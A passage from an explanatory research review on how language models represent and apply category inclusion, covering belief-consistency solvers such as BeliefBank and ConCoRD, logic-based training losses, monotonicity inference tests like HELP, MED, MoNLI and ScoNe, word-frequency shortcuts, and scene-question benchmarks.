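The outcome with the lowest total penalty is now that a poodle is a bird without a tail. One more correct answer can reverse this. Macaw could also accept, with confidence 0.8, that a poodle is a mammal, and a constraint could state that no mammal is a bird. Keeping the belief that a poodle is a bird would then mean rejecting both the belief that it is a dog and the belief that it is a mammal, for a penalty of 1.7. Rejecting the bird belief would carry a penalty of only 1.1, so the solver would go back to rejecting it.

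In practice, the solver both corrected wrong answers and reversed correct ones. Macaw answered that a pine is both a plant and a vertebrate. Rejecting "plant" would have conflicted with several other answers, including that a pine is a tree, so the solver rejected "vertebrate". But the solver also reversed Macaw's correct answer that a rat is not a cat. Kassner and colleagues had added weak backward rules, such as "if X has a tail, X is a dog or a cat or...", to stop the solver from making everything false. Answers such as "rats catch mice" triggered enough of these rules to outweigh the rule that should have prevented a rat from being classified as a cat.

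### Reminding the model of earlier answers

The other repair, feedback, adds three earlier answers about the same animal or plant to the prompt for the next question. For example, Macaw wrongly answered that a swallow has gills, but it answered correctly after a reminder that swallows are not fish. The earlier answers are either picked at random or "relevant", meaning they would clash most strongly with a yes or a no to the new question.

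The questions arrived in ten batches, so later prompts could draw on more answers. The scores after the last batch were:

| System | Accuracy (F1) | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Macaw alone | 69.3% | 72.5% |
| Random reminders on the same topic | 77.8% | 72.3% |
| Relevant reminders | 79.5% | 81.0% |
| Solver | 85.8% | 96.0% |
| Relevant reminders and solver | 86.6% | 97.0% |

The solver's 96% consistency mostly shows that it works as intended, because Kassner and colleagues scored consistency with the same rules they gave the solver. Its gain in accuracy is also not fully independent of those rules, because they produced many of the labels.

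Feedback reveals more about the model because Macaw itself gives the new answer. Random reminders raised accuracy by 8.5 points without improving consistency, while relevant ones improved both. In one case, the mistaken reminder "a poodle is not a mammal" made Macaw withdraw its correct answer that a poodle is a dog. The change reduced accuracy, but it follows from the reminder if all dogs are mammals. A single case is weak evidence, though, and the word "not" may instead have pushed Macaw towards "no".

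### Soft rules and strict inclusion

BeliefBank's implications come from six ConceptNet relations: what a thing is, has, consists of, is part of, is like and can do. Only the first is category inclusion. Kassner and colleagues report one consistency score for all the rules, so their results do not show how often Macaw broke the rules about inclusion.

The other implications allow exceptions. A Manx is a cat, for example, but some Manx cats have no tail. A model that denied that a Manx has a tail would still break the rule that cats have tails, and its answer would be scored as wrong against the label derived from that rule. Strict inclusion has no exceptions, so if all cats are mammals and a Manx is a cat, then a Manx is a mammal.

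In an obsolete draft of the study, *Enriching a Model's Notion of Belief using a Persistent Memory* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021), three crowd workers judged whether each rule held always, usually, sometimes, rarely or never, and their ratings helped set its weight. The final version uses a single weight for all the exclusions and forward implications, so "dogs have tails" counts as much as "dogs are mammals". In the poodle example, a weight of 0.2 for the tail rule would have prevented the mistake, because the solver could have kept the poodle as a dog without a tail for a total of 0.8.

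The exclusion rules are closer to strict logic, but they assume that categories at the same level of a hierarchy never overlap. That assumption is false if a hierarchy lists "pet" next to "mammal" under "animal". A real overlap between the two would also count as two violations, because each exclusion consists of two rules.

### Getting the rules from a model

BeliefBank's solver relies on hand-written rules. *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) replaces them with the judgements of a second model. Its system, ConCoRD, leaves both models unchanged. It turns each of the original model's answers into a statement and uses the second model, which is trained on inference, to judge whether one statement entails or contradicts another. A solver then weighs those judgements against the original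 model's confidence.

Mitchell and colleagues tested two sizes of Macaw on BeliefBank and compared the inferred relations with BeliefBank's own rules:

| System | Large: F1 | Large: consistency | 3B: F1 | 3B: consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macaw alone | 83.1% | 83.5% | 85.5% | 87.1% |
| Solver with BeliefBank's rules | 86.2% | 93.4% | 90.5% | 93.6% |
| ConCoRD | 91.4% | 92.0% | 93.1% | 94.7% |

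In Mitchell and colleagues' study, Macaw-Large starts well above the 69.3% and 72.5% that Kassner and colleagues reported for the same size of Macaw. The two studies used somewhat different versions of the data, so only the gains within each study are comparable. ConCoRD improved consistency with BeliefBank's rules, which determine the consistency score, even though it never received them. It was also more accurate than the solver that had those rules, possibly because a model judging each pair of statements can ignore a rule that doesn't fit a particular animal.

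An experiment that used only one kind of relation at a time comes closest to separating exclusion from implication. Macaw-Large's accuracy was 89.2% with only contradictions and 82.7% with only entailments, the latter slightly worse than with no repair. This is consistent with a model that mainly errs by answering yes too often. But the 3B model did better with only entailments (91.7%) than with only contradictions (86.5%), so neither kind of relation is generally more useful. The entailments also cover both category inclusion and properties, so the experiment doesn't isolate inclusion.

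*Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023) describes REFLEX, a system in which the model supplies its own rules. The model gives reasons for each possible answer to a multiple-choice question, then reasons for those reasons, and so on. The system asks the model whether it accepts each statement and each step of reasoning, adds the negation of every statement, and passes the whole network to a solver. A typical network has over 350 statements. In one example, the model accepted that spiders give live birth, giving as reasons that rodents give live birth and that a spider is a rodent.

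Kassner and colleagues kept the 11-billion-parameter model fixed and tested it on three sets of school-style questions rather than on BeliefBank. Consistency rose from 86–88% to about 96% on each set, while accuracy changed by no more than one point. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) notes that BeliefBank, ConCoRD and REFLEX all measure consistency as one minus the conditional violation rate. However, REFLEX applies this measure to rules that the model generated, so its scores are not comparable with the other two and do not show whether the gain extends to rules from other sources.

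Those generated rules can also misapply category inclusion. The model derived "spiders catch their prey with trickery" from "some animals catch their prey with trickery" and "a spider is a kind of animal". This does not follow, because a narrower category inherits only what is true of every member of the broader one. Bad rules of various kinds contributed to about a tenth of the 50 wrong answers that Kassner and colleagues checked.

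### Training the model on the rules

In all three systems, the improvement comes from software around the model, and whether it says anything about the model's own representation of categories is a separate question. Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025), in *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, instead changed the model's weights. They used the semantic loss, a training penalty that *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (2017) introduced. It adds up the probabilities of all the combinations of answers that satisfy a rule and takes the negative logarithm of the total. For the rule "if A, then B", the only forbidden combination is yes to A and no to B, so the loss is

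$$L = -\ln\bigl(1 - p_A(1-p_B)\bigr),$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the probabilities that the model accepts A and B. If a model gives "a poodle is a dog" 0.9 and "a poodle is a mammal" 0.6, the rule holds with probability 0.64 and the loss is 0.45. Raising the second probability to 0.9 cuts the loss to 0.09. But lowering the first to 0.1 cuts it further, to 0.04, even though the model then denies that a poodle is a dog. To prevent this, Calanzone and colleagues also used a version that ties A to its correct label.

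Calanzone and colleagues used a logical loss to train Macaw-Large on sentences about seven animals and plants, then tested it on the other 85 in BeliefBank. Its consistency on implications rose from 83% to 99% and its F1 score from 81% to 96%, both higher than ConCoRD's 91%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same sentences reduced the F1 score to 3%, because most sentences in the data are false and the model learned to reject nearly everything, but consistency was still 72%. This training set left out sentences that appear only as conclusions of rules. When the researchers included many of those, ordinary fine-tuning reached 97% and 98% with about the same number of sentences, so the logical loss helped most when the model had to infer the conclusions.

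These gains extended to new animals and plants, but the rules were the same in training and testing. Calanzone and colleagues used Llama-2-7B to test whether training on one kind of rule helped with another. They also tested negation consistency, which requires different answers to "an albatross is a bird" and "an albatross is not a bird".

| Training | Accuracy (F1) | Consistency on implications | Consistency on negation |
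|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 45% | 34% |
| Negation only | 22% | 14% | 48% |
| Implications only | 98% | 99% | 1% |
| Both | 75% | 76% | 82% |

After training on implications, the model handled them almost perfectly but got nearly every negation wrong. It scored 98% F1 on the plain sentences and gave nearly every negated sentence the same answer as its plain version, so it must have been ignoring the word "not". Joint training fixed most of this but lowered both F1 and the score on implications by more than 20 points.

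The 48% from training on negation alone is an average of widely different results. The model was consistent in 92% of cases when it had to answer "true" or "false" and in 100% with "yes" or "no", but in only 1% with "correct" or "incorrect" and 0% with "right" or "wrong". This dependence on the answer words suggests that the model did not learn negation in general.

Much newer models can still answer inconsistently when questions involve negation. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 was only 50% consistent on nested negations, such as "it is not the case that X is not Y", compared with 86% on other propositional logic. Those questions were not about categories, but the same weakness could affect a test that asks for denials as well as affirmations.

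In an experiment that bears more directly on inclusion, Calanzone and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on facts about six broad categories, such as dogs and boats, and tested whether it applied their properties to 432 narrower ones. Consistency on implications rose from 63% to 80%, and accuracy from 21% to 72%. However, the test included only properties that the narrower category shares with the broader one, so some of the gain could come from the model answering yes more often. Consistency on the contrapositives of the same implications (if the conclusion is false, so is the condition) fell from 84% to 59%.

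### Separating the rules in newer models

In *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026) scored inclusion, transitivity and exclusion separately, which BeliefBank does not do. They tested Gemma-3, Llama-3 and Qwen3 models on statements from Open English Wordnet, after removing ambiguous and obscure words, and did not try to repair the answers.

These models had only learned to continue text, so Richardson and colleagues measured how likely "dog" and "mammal" were after "A Golden Retriever is a". Because plausible next words take probability away from each other, they raised each word's odds by an amount that reflected how many such words there were. They then calculated the probability that the rule held, and counted a success if it was higher than it would be if every statement had a probability of 0.5. That threshold is 0.75 for an implication,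 0.875 for transitivity and 0.5 for exclusion, so scores for different rules are not directly comparable.

| Model | Implication | Transitivity | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3, 270 million parameters | 79.7% | 81.0% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-3, 12 billion | 45.2% | 40.4% | 54.7% |
| Llama-3.2, 1 billion | 68.7% | 52.7% | 64.0% |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 50.0% | 35.2% | 60.0% |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 82.8% | 76.4% | 58.2% |
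| Qwen3, 14 billion | 64.1% | 56.4% | 65.9% |

In all three families, the largest model did much worse than the smallest on implication and transitivity, but not consistently worse on exclusion. Gemma-3's average probabilities suggest why. From the smallest model to the largest, the average probability for the narrower word rose from 0.53 to 0.70, while the average for the broader word fell from 0.70 to 0.45. With those averages, the implication rule holds with probability 0.84 in the smallest model, which passes, and about 0.62 in the largest, which fails.

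Richardson and colleagues warn against concluding that larger models reason worse. A simpler explanation is that people are more likely to call a golden retriever a dog than a mammal, so a model that predicts their writing better should prefer "dog". The adjustment for competing words evidently doesn't remove that preference. The same problem makes gap-filling a poor test of transitivity.

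## Replacing a word with a broader or narrower one in an inference

When a model fills a gap, it has to choose between "dog" and "mammal". An inference test avoids this by giving the model two complete sentences and asking whether the first (the premise) entails the second (the conclusion). If the sentences differ only in that one has "spaniel" where the other has "dog", the right answer depends on both category inclusion and the rest of the sentence.

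### Upward and downward positions

"Some spaniels bark" entails "some dogs bark", because any barking spaniel is a barking dog. The reverse doesn't follow, since all the barking dogs might be terriers. With "no", the entailment runs from the broader word to the narrower one. "No dogs bark" entails "no spaniels bark", but the reverse doesn't follow, because terriers might bark.

Linguists call this property monotonicity. A position in a sentence is upward if a broader word can replace the word there without turning a true sentence false, and downward if a narrower word can. "Every" creates one position of each kind. "Every dog is a mammal" entails "every spaniel is a mammal", with a narrower subject, and "every dog is an animal", with a broader word at the end. Both inferences are really transitivity. If $A' \subseteq A$ and $B \subseteq B'$, then from $A \subseteq B$ we get

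$$A' \subseteq A \subseteq B \subseteq B'.$$

Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues (2019), in *Can neural networks understand monotonicity reasoning?*, list the directions for common quantifiers, including these:

| Quantifier | Noun after it | Rest of the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| some, several, a few | upward | upward |
| every, each, all | downward | upward |
| no, few, at most three | downward | downward |
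| most | neither | upward |
| exactly three | neither | neither |

Many other words create downward positions, among them "not", "without", "rarely", "deny" and "if". A second such word reverses the direction again. Everyone without a dog is also without a spaniel, so "without" is downward. But "no one without a spaniel may enter" entails "no one without a dog may enter", which has the broader word. Let $d$ be the number of downward expressions that apply to a position, and let $r$ be $+1$ if the new word is broader and $-1$ if it is narrower. As long as nothing like "exactly three" intervenes, the inference is valid if and only if

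$$r \times (-1)^d = 1.$$

A model has to identify both which word is broader and which direction of replacement the sentence allows. If half the correct answers are yes, a model that gets the direction right but can only guess whether "spaniel" or "dog" is broader will score about 50% on both upward and downward items. If it instead gets every inclusion right but ignores "no" and "not", it will score 100% on upward items and 0% on downward ones. A downward score near zero is therefore evidence that the model has learned inclusion, or something that closely tracks it, and is applying it in the wrong direction.

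### HELP and MED

Ordinary training data contains few downward inferences. Yanaka and colleagues counted only 77 in MultiNLI, a standard collection of about 392,000 sentence pairs for training models on inference. To supply more, Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues generated about 36,000 pairs in *HELP* (2019), of which 21,192 were downward and 7,784 upward. A program took sentences from an annotated corpus, worked out the direction of each position, and replaced a word using WordNet or deleted a phrase. The researchers checked 500 pairs by hand and judged 146 unnatural, including one that used "driving happening" as a broader term for "driving experience".

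"HELP: A Dataset for Identifying Shortcomings of Neural Models in Monotonicity Reasoning" tested BERT on 30 upward and 30 downward problems after training it on MultiNLI with and without HELP. Scores are correlations, with 100 for perfect answers, about 0 for guessing and −100 if every answer is reversed. Without HELP, BERT scored 50 on the upward problems and −68 on the downward ones. With HELP, it scored 67 and 30. Replacing HELP with about 500,000 pairs that covered multiple quantifiers, but did not swap words for broader or narrower ones, raised the downward score only to −49. The kind of example evidently mattered more than the number, although 30 problems give only a rough measure.

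MED, the test set from the other 2019 study, is much larger, with 1,820 upward pairs, 3,270 downward pairs and 292 where neither direction is valid. Most come from crowd workers, who made a marked part of a sentence more specific. Three other workers then judged each of the 15,339 resulting pairs, and Yanaka and colleagues kept only the 3,354 for which all three gave the logically correct answer. People also make errors with quantified statements, but this selection removed most of the pairs they find confusing. The researchers then added reversed versions of some pairs, along with 1,314 problems from linguistics publications and earlier test sets.

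| Model | Training data | Upward | Downward |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM | SNLI | 71.1% | 45.2% |
| KIM | SNLI | 78.8% | 30.3% |
| BERT | MultiNLI | 82.7% | 22.8% |
| BERT | MultiNLI and HELP | 76.0% | 70.3% |

ESIM and KIM are older networks, and SNLI is another large collection of sentence pairs. KIM also uses a database of word relations, but this did not help it with downward inferences. In the first three rows, the downward score falls as the upward score rises, as one would expect if the models increasingly relied on a rule that works in only one direction.

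BERT's 22.8% is only a rough measure of how well it handles category inclusion, because just 477 of the downward pairs depend on a relation between words, such as "music" and "rock 'n' roll". BERT got 46.1% of those right. The other 2,793 mostly add or remove phrases, for example by inferring that someone who has never had a girlfriend has never had one taller than themselves. BERT scored 18.8% on these, perhaps because it rejected conclusions simply for containing extra words. HELP raised the downward scores to 64.6% on pairs that depend on word relations and 71.2% on the rest, but it lowered accuracy on upward pairs that depend on word relations from 81.0% to 70.8%.

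Training on HELP also lowered BERT's accuracy from 74.2% to 28.7% on 240 upward problems in which one downward expression applies inside another. The two reversals cancel out, so a model that ignores both expressions still gets the right answer. After training on HELP, BERT seems to have reversed the direction only once.

BERT also failed to distinguish "few" from "a few". Of the 394 problems that every model got wrong, 148 were downward problems with "few". When Yanaka and colleagues changed "few" to "a few", which makes the positions upward, BERT gave the same answers.

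Finally, they trained BERT on HELP examples of a single direction. More upward examples made it better at upward inferences and worse at downward ones, and the opposite happened with downward examples. This trade-off suggests that the model had not learned how quantifiers set the direction. It is weaker evidence of a general limit than the failure on double reversals, though, because training on one direction alone does little to teach a model what distinguishes the two.

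### New combinations and invented words

A better test of whether a model has learned the rule is to train it on some combinations of quantifier and replacement and test it on others. *Do Neural Models Learn Systematicity of Monotonicity Inference in Natural Language?* (Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues, 2020) does this with sentences generated from a small grammar. It uses four upward quantifiers, four downward ones and seven kinds of replacement, such as swapping in a hypernym or deleting an adjective.

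In the hardest condition, the models trained on 14 of the 56 combinations of quantifier and replacement, which covered one quantifier with every kind of replacement and every quantifier with one kind. A model might learn from "no animals ran" that no dogs ran, and from "some small dogs ran" that some dogs ran. It would then have to infer that "no dogs ran" entails "no small dogs ran". BERT got about 75% of such cases right, while two other networks were close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the training data also included every replacement for one more upward and one more downward quantifier, BERT reached 100% on the remaining quantifiers.

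This success depended on sentence structure. Accuracy fell significantly when test sentences began with an adverb, as in "Slowly, several small dogs ran", although the adverb has no effect on the inference. Clauses embedded in other clauses caused more errors. After training on sentences with at most one embedded clause, BERT scored 75% on sentences with two and 55% on sentences with three.

In the reverse experiment, BERT learned to judge sentences with two embedded clauses perfectly but scored only 50% on sentences with none. Anyone who can work out whether a broader or narrower word can be substituted in "some animals which chased some cats which followed no dogs ran" should be able to do so in "no dogs ran", so BERT must have learned patterns tied to the longer sentences.

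Goodwin, Sinha and O'Donnell (2020), in *Probing Linguistic Systematicity*, kept the structure fixed and changed the nouns and verbs instead. They trained four networks, all simpler than BERT, to identify which of seven relations held between two sentences of an artificial language. Its nouns and verbs formed small hierarchies, like "dogs", "mammals" and "animals". The networks scored between 93% and 96% on new sentences made from familiar words.

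Goodwin and colleagues then introduced words that the networks had never seen, and reversed the order of each sentence pair that the networks classified correctly. If "all blickets wug" entails "all red blickets wug", the relation in the opposite order must be reverse entailment. This measures consistency in the same way as a valid converse, and doesn't require knowing what "blicket" means.

For six of the seven relations, at least 87% of the correct answers were still correct after the reversal. The exception was pairs of exact opposites, such as "all blickets wug" and "some blickets don't wug". The relation is the same in both orders, but the networks identified it again in only 57% to 67% of cases. With nine times as much training data, the range was 66% to 84%. The scores also varied widely from one set of invented words to another, so the networks had not learned to apply "all", "some"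 and "don't" reliably to new nouns.

Part of this inconsistency may be ordinary inaccuracy, because the networks' accuracy on opposites varied widely. When both sentences in an opposite pair used the same invented noun and verb, so that the meanings of those words didn't matter, accuracy ranged from 24% to 91% across the four networks with the smaller training set.

### Hypernym swaps under "not"

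*Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (Geiger, Richardson and Potts, 2020) introduces MoNLI, the dataset that comes closest to testing category inclusion alone. Each of its 2,678 examples replaces one noun with a broader or narrower one from WordNet. In 1,202 of them, the noun is in the scope of "not", as in the inference that if three children are not holding plants, they are not holding flowers. Every pair of sentences appears in both orders, so "entails" is the right answer for exactly half the examples. Geiger and colleagues used only sentences and replacement words that occur in SNLI, so unfamiliar vocabulary can't explain a model's failures.

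After training on SNLI, BERT scored 94.4% on examples without "not" and 2.2% on examples with it. The second score is also a sign of knowledge, because guessing would give 50% and BERT could choose the wrong answer so consistently only by distinguishing the two nouns in some relevant way. SNLI has only 38 examples with a negation in both sentences, so it provided little training in how "not" affects an inference. Adding MultiNLI, which has about 18,000 such examples, made almost no difference, perhaps because few of them depend on replacing a word under the negation.

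Geiger and colleagues then fine-tuned BERT on some of the negated examples and tested it on others with different nouns. Accuracy rose to 90.0%, while the score on SNLI stayed at about 90%. BERT had never seen the test nouns replaced under "not", so it could not have memorised the answer for each noun. The test was narrow, though, because 152 of its 200 examples involved "dog" or "building".

BERT's knowledge of the nouns came mostly from its original training on text. A model with the same architecture but without that training reached only 62.3% after fine-tuning on the negated examples, compared with 96.7% for one that had the training but had never seen SNLI.

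### Looking for the relation inside BERT

A simple procedure for solving MoNLI is to find which noun is broader, then reverse the answer if the sentence contains "not". Geiger and colleagues looked for this procedure inside the fine-tuned BERT. They first trained probes on its internal vectors at 36 places (12 layers for each of the two nouns and for a marker that BERT uses to summarise its input). At nearly all of these places, a probe could identify which noun was broader, though probes can find information that a model never uses.

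The experimenters therefore changed BERT's internal vectors and checked whether its answers changed. Suppose BERT is judging whether "she does not own a dog" entails "she does not own a spaniel", and correctly answers yes. The experimenters replace one of its vectors with the corresponding vector from when BERT judged whether "he saw a spaniel" entails "he saw a dog". If that vector encodes which noun is broader, BERT should now answer as if the noun after "not" had been replaced with a broader one, and switch to no. If the copied vector comes from another example in which a narrower noun replaces a broader one, the answer should stay the same.

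Geiger and colleagues made about seven million swaps, one for every pair of examples, at a promising place in BERT, the third layer above the replaced noun in the conclusion. They found groups of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples within which every swap had the predicted effect. If swaps changed the answers at random, the expected number of groups of more than 20 examples would be below $10^{-8}$. In the groups they found, at least, BERT uses something that plays the role of the relation between the nouns.

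The largest group covers less than 4% of MoNLI and only 13 of its 69 narrower nouns. But its size isn't a measure of how often the swaps worked overall, because a group can't contain even one failed swap. By a rough calculation, if 95% of all swaps worked and the failures were random, the largest group without a failure would still have fewer than 90 examples. BERT may also store the relation elsewhere for other nouns, and the search did not check every possible group.

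Language models can also learn whether a position is upward or downward without being trained on inference. Words such as "any" and "ever" are mostly acceptable only in downward positions. For example, "no dogs ever bark" is fine, but "some dogs ever bark" isn't. In *Language Models Use Monotonicity to Assess NPI Licensing*, Jumelet, Denić and colleagues (2021) trained an older type of network to predict the next word in Wikipedia articles. A probe could then distinguish upward from downward positions with 97% accuracy.

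When the researchers trained the probe on eight kinds of context and tested it on a ninth, accuracy ranged from 66% for superlatives to 97% for negative determiners such as "no". Removing every sentence with words like "any" and "ever" from the networks' training text lowered overall accuracy only to 95%. If BERT also learned the direction of inference this way, its 2.2% accuracy on MoNLI means it failed to use that information when comparing two sentences.

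### One negation or two

Fine-tuning on MoNLI could teach a model how negation works, or only to reverse its answer whenever "not" appears. *ScoNe* (She, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes these possibilities by rewriting each of the 1,202 negated examples in six ways. In some versions, the negation applies to another part of the sentence, as in "the cowboy did not fear anything, until he fell off a horse". In others, two negations apply to the noun being replaced, as in "there is no way that the cowboy did not fall off a horse".

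They fine-tuned DeBERTa, a later variant of BERT, and prompted text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022. The last column gives text-davinci-003's results with the best prompt, which included worked examples and an instruction to reason step by step.

| Negation | DeBERTa, general inference data | With MoNLI added | With MoNLI and ScoNe added | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0% | 96.2% | 100% | 99% |
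| One, elsewhere in the sentence | 86.0% | 87.5% | 100% | 97% |
| One, applying to the noun | 5.0% | 100% | 100% | 69% |
| Two, both applying to the noun | 91.0% | 8.9% | 100% | 89% |

Training on MoNLI fixed DeBERTa's errors with one negation but caused new errors with two. The model still scored 87.5% when the negation did not apply to the replaced word, so it was not reversing its answer at every "not". When two negations applied, however, it reversed its answer only once. Training on HELP had the same effect on BERT. Training on ScoNe then brought every score to 100%, on nouns that the model had not seen replaced in training. DeBERTa could therefore learn the full pattern, but it did not learn how to handle two negations from examples with one.

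The results for text-davinci-003 are harder to interpret. It scored 69% in the third row, where a model that ignored negation would score 0%. But in another version, with one negation on the noun and another elsewhere, it scored below 50%.

She and colleagues also tested it on short stories. In one, Glen dislikes learning maths and discovers that his new school requires a calculus course. The model then has to continue the story. Its continuations fitted the story 92% of the time without worked examples and 95% with them. To continue the story coherently, the model must still connect calculus with maths and register the negation. A formal entailment question can therefore underestimate how well a model handles the same words in ordinary text, although many more answers count as correct for a story.

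### Common words and remembered conclusions

Broader words also tend to be more common. Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025), in *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, compared pairs of verbs in WordNet, such as "whisper" and "talk", and found that the broader verb was about three times as frequent on average. A model could therefore do well on upward inferences by accepting any replacement of a word with a more common one, without representing inclusion.

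A model that accepted a replacement whenever the new noun was more common would produce much the same results as one that knew the inclusions and ignored "not". It would accept the step from "some spaniels bark" to "some dogs bark" and reject the step from "no dogs bark" to "no spaniels bark". Without a check on word frequency, BERT's scores of 94.4% and 2.2% on MoNLI fit both explanations. The results from swapping vectors also fit both, because a vector that encoded which noun is more common would have the same effect wherever frequency and inclusion agree.

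The two come apart when the narrower word is commoner, as with "dog" and "mammal". All four of these inferences are valid, and the invented verb "dax" prevents a model from relying on what it knows about barking:

| Inference | Shortcut's answer |
|---|---|
| Some spaniels dax, so some dogs dax | accept |
| Some dogs dax, so some mammals dax | reject |
| No dogs dax, so no spaniels dax | reject |
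| No mammals dax, so no dogs dax | accept |

A model that ignores negation but knows the inclusions would accept the first two and reject the last two.

The invented verb matters because models also tend to accept conclusions that they would label true even without the premise. McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, studied both tendencies in LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM-540B. They used pairs of sentences with different verb phrases, in which the inference holds in only one direction. For example, buying a company entails owning it, but not the reverse.

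To isolate the effect of memory, McKenna and colleagues replaced each premise with a random one about the same people or things, so that the conclusion almost never followed. For example, they asked whether George Bush's residence in Texas entails that he is a politician from Texas. The three models were about twice as likely to say yes when they had judged the conclusion true in a separate question.

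To isolate the effect of frequency, they also replaced the names with placeholders such as "location X", so the models had little memorized information to use. The models were then 1.6 to 2.0 times as likely to accept a false inference when the premise used the rarer of the two phrases.

McKenna and colleagues then returned to the original pairs. For each cue, memory and frequency, they compared pairs where the cue points to the right answer with pairs where it points to the wrong one. On their scale, 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The memory scores come from pairs with real names, and the frequency scores from pairs with placeholders.

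| Model | Memory helps | Memory misleads | Frequency helps | Frequency misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 65.5 | 8.1 | 55.3 | 34.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 85.0 | 10.8 | 50.4 | 35.0 |
| PaLM-540B | 79.1 | 31.5 | 59.9 | 47.3 |

Misleading memories lowered scores far more than misleading frequencies did. This effect came largely from the names, since replacing them with placeholders shrank LLaMA's gap between helpful and misleading memories from 57 points to 18. All three models still scored well above chance when frequency was misleading, so they weren't relying on it alone.

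When a question uses familiar categories, a model may judge the inference by whether its conclusion is true instead of whether it follows. "Some dogs bark" does not entail "some spaniels bark", but a model may say that it does because spaniels do bark. "Every dog has gills" does entail "every spaniel has gills", but a model may deny it because the conclusion is absurd. A test containing only valid inferences with true conclusions would miss both errors.

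The frequency cue still affected newer models in 2025. Cheng, Wang and Steedman tested four of them on the same kind of verb pairs. The largest, Llama-3-70B, scored 84 when frequency pointed to the right answer and 71 when it pointed to the wrong one. McKenna and colleagues used a different scale, so the size of this drop can't be compared with theirs.

Fine-tuning apparently increased the model's dependence on word frequency. *Neutralizing Bias in LLM Reasoning using Entailment Graphs* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes counterfactual training data built to stop models from relying on remembered conclusions. Training the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 on data of this kind raised its score from 74 to 85 where frequency favored the right answer, but only from 62 to 63 where it favored the wrong one. This was probably because the valid conclusions in the new data also tended to use more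 common verbs.

It is unclear whether current models still do worse on downward inferences. Cheng and colleagues did not score upward and downward positions separately, and their verb pairs don't test category nouns. Double reversals could still cause errors in 2026, since GPT-5.4 was inconsistent on questions about other subjects that contained nested negations. The large gaps on HELP, MED and MoNLI come from models released before 2020. DeBERTa scored perfectly after training on ScoNe, so even a fairly small model can close such a gap on sentences like those it was trained on.

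## Hypernym questions about described and pictured scenes

In an inference test, the two sentences differ by only one word, so it is clear which category inclusion matters. This is less clear in everyday questions. For example, someone who reads a description of a beach and is asked whether any animals were there must notice that the description mentions a dog. Several recent tests use questions of this kind about scenes described in text or shown in pictures.

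### From dog to animal in a described scene

Qin and colleagues built TaxonomiGQA from GQA, a collection of photographs, each with questions and a list of the objects it shows. A program turned each list into sentences, so a model can answer without the photograph. If the description mentions a dog on a yellow surfboard, the model must first say whether the scene has any dogs. It then answers the same question with "dog" replaced by "canine", "mammal", "vertebrate" and "animal" in turn.

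Some questions add a property, such as whether there is a white dog. If there is one, then by upward monotonicity there is a white animal. A "no" doesn't imply that there is no white animal, because the scene could still contain a white cat. Qin and colleagues therefore left out questions where another object in the scene shared a broader category with the dog.

The four negatives that go with each question ask about absent things outside the dog's category chain, such as fruit, so the right answer is always no. As noted earlier, a model gets credit for a question only if it also gets the negatives right. The dataset covers 1,342 scenes and 126 category chains. It has 29,604 questions, 20,270 of them with a broader term, and the negatives bring the total to 148,020. Qin and colleagues report three scores:

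- *Overall accuracy* is the share of all questions for which the model gets credit.
- *Conditional accuracy* is that share for the broader terms alone, counting only cases where the model got credit for the original word.
- *Hierarchical consistency*, defined earlier, is the share of original questions for which the model gets credit at every level of the chain.

Conditional accuracy comes closest to isolating the use of an inclusion, but a bias towards "no" can inflate it. For about 40% of the questions, the right answer is "no" even with the original word, as when the dog is brown and the question asks about a white one. A model that always answered "no" would have an overall accuracy of about 40%. Its conditional accuracy would be 100%, because the only original questions it answered correctly would be those where "no" stays right at every level.

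Qin and colleagues compared seven text-only models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with versions further trained on pictures and text. Every model was given only the written descriptions. The vision-trained version did better in six of the seven pairs. The exception was LLaVA-1.5, which builds on the text-only model Vicuna. The gap was clearest for Qwen2.5, particularly in conditional accuracy and hierarchical consistency.

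Memorised answers from GQA can't explain the gap. Without the description, the vision-trained models got between 49% and 60% of the original questions right, when guessing would give 50%. With the description, they got between 89% and 99%. The two models with the clearest leads, Qwen2.5-VL and Molmo, had not trained on GQA. Molmo's lead could also come from its training to follow instructions, which its text-only base, Qwen2, did not have.

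The advantage also appeared in a task that required inference from a broader category to a narrower one. Using Rodriguez and colleagues' 2025 dataset, Qin and colleagues asked, for example, whether robins are daxable given that all birds are daxable.

| Text-only model | Vision-trained version | Text-only accuracy | Vision-trained accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | LLaVA-1.5 | 50% | 74% |
| Qwen2 | Molmo | 60% | 81% |
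| Llama-3.1 | Llama-3.2 Vision | 50% | 68% |
| Mistral-v0.2-Instruct | LLaVA-NeXT | 69% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct | Qwen2.5-VL-Instruct | 78% | 83% |
| Llama-3.1-Instruct | Llama-3.2 Vision Instruct | 51% | 50% |
| Qwen2-Instruct | LLaVA-OneVision | 84% | 81% |

LLaVA-1.5 gained the most here, although it was the exception on the scenes. The dataset has one negative question for each positive one, so a model could score 50% by always answering yes if each question is scored separately. Some of the larger gains may therefore come from a model learning to answer yes/no questions at all.

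### Stating an inclusion and using it

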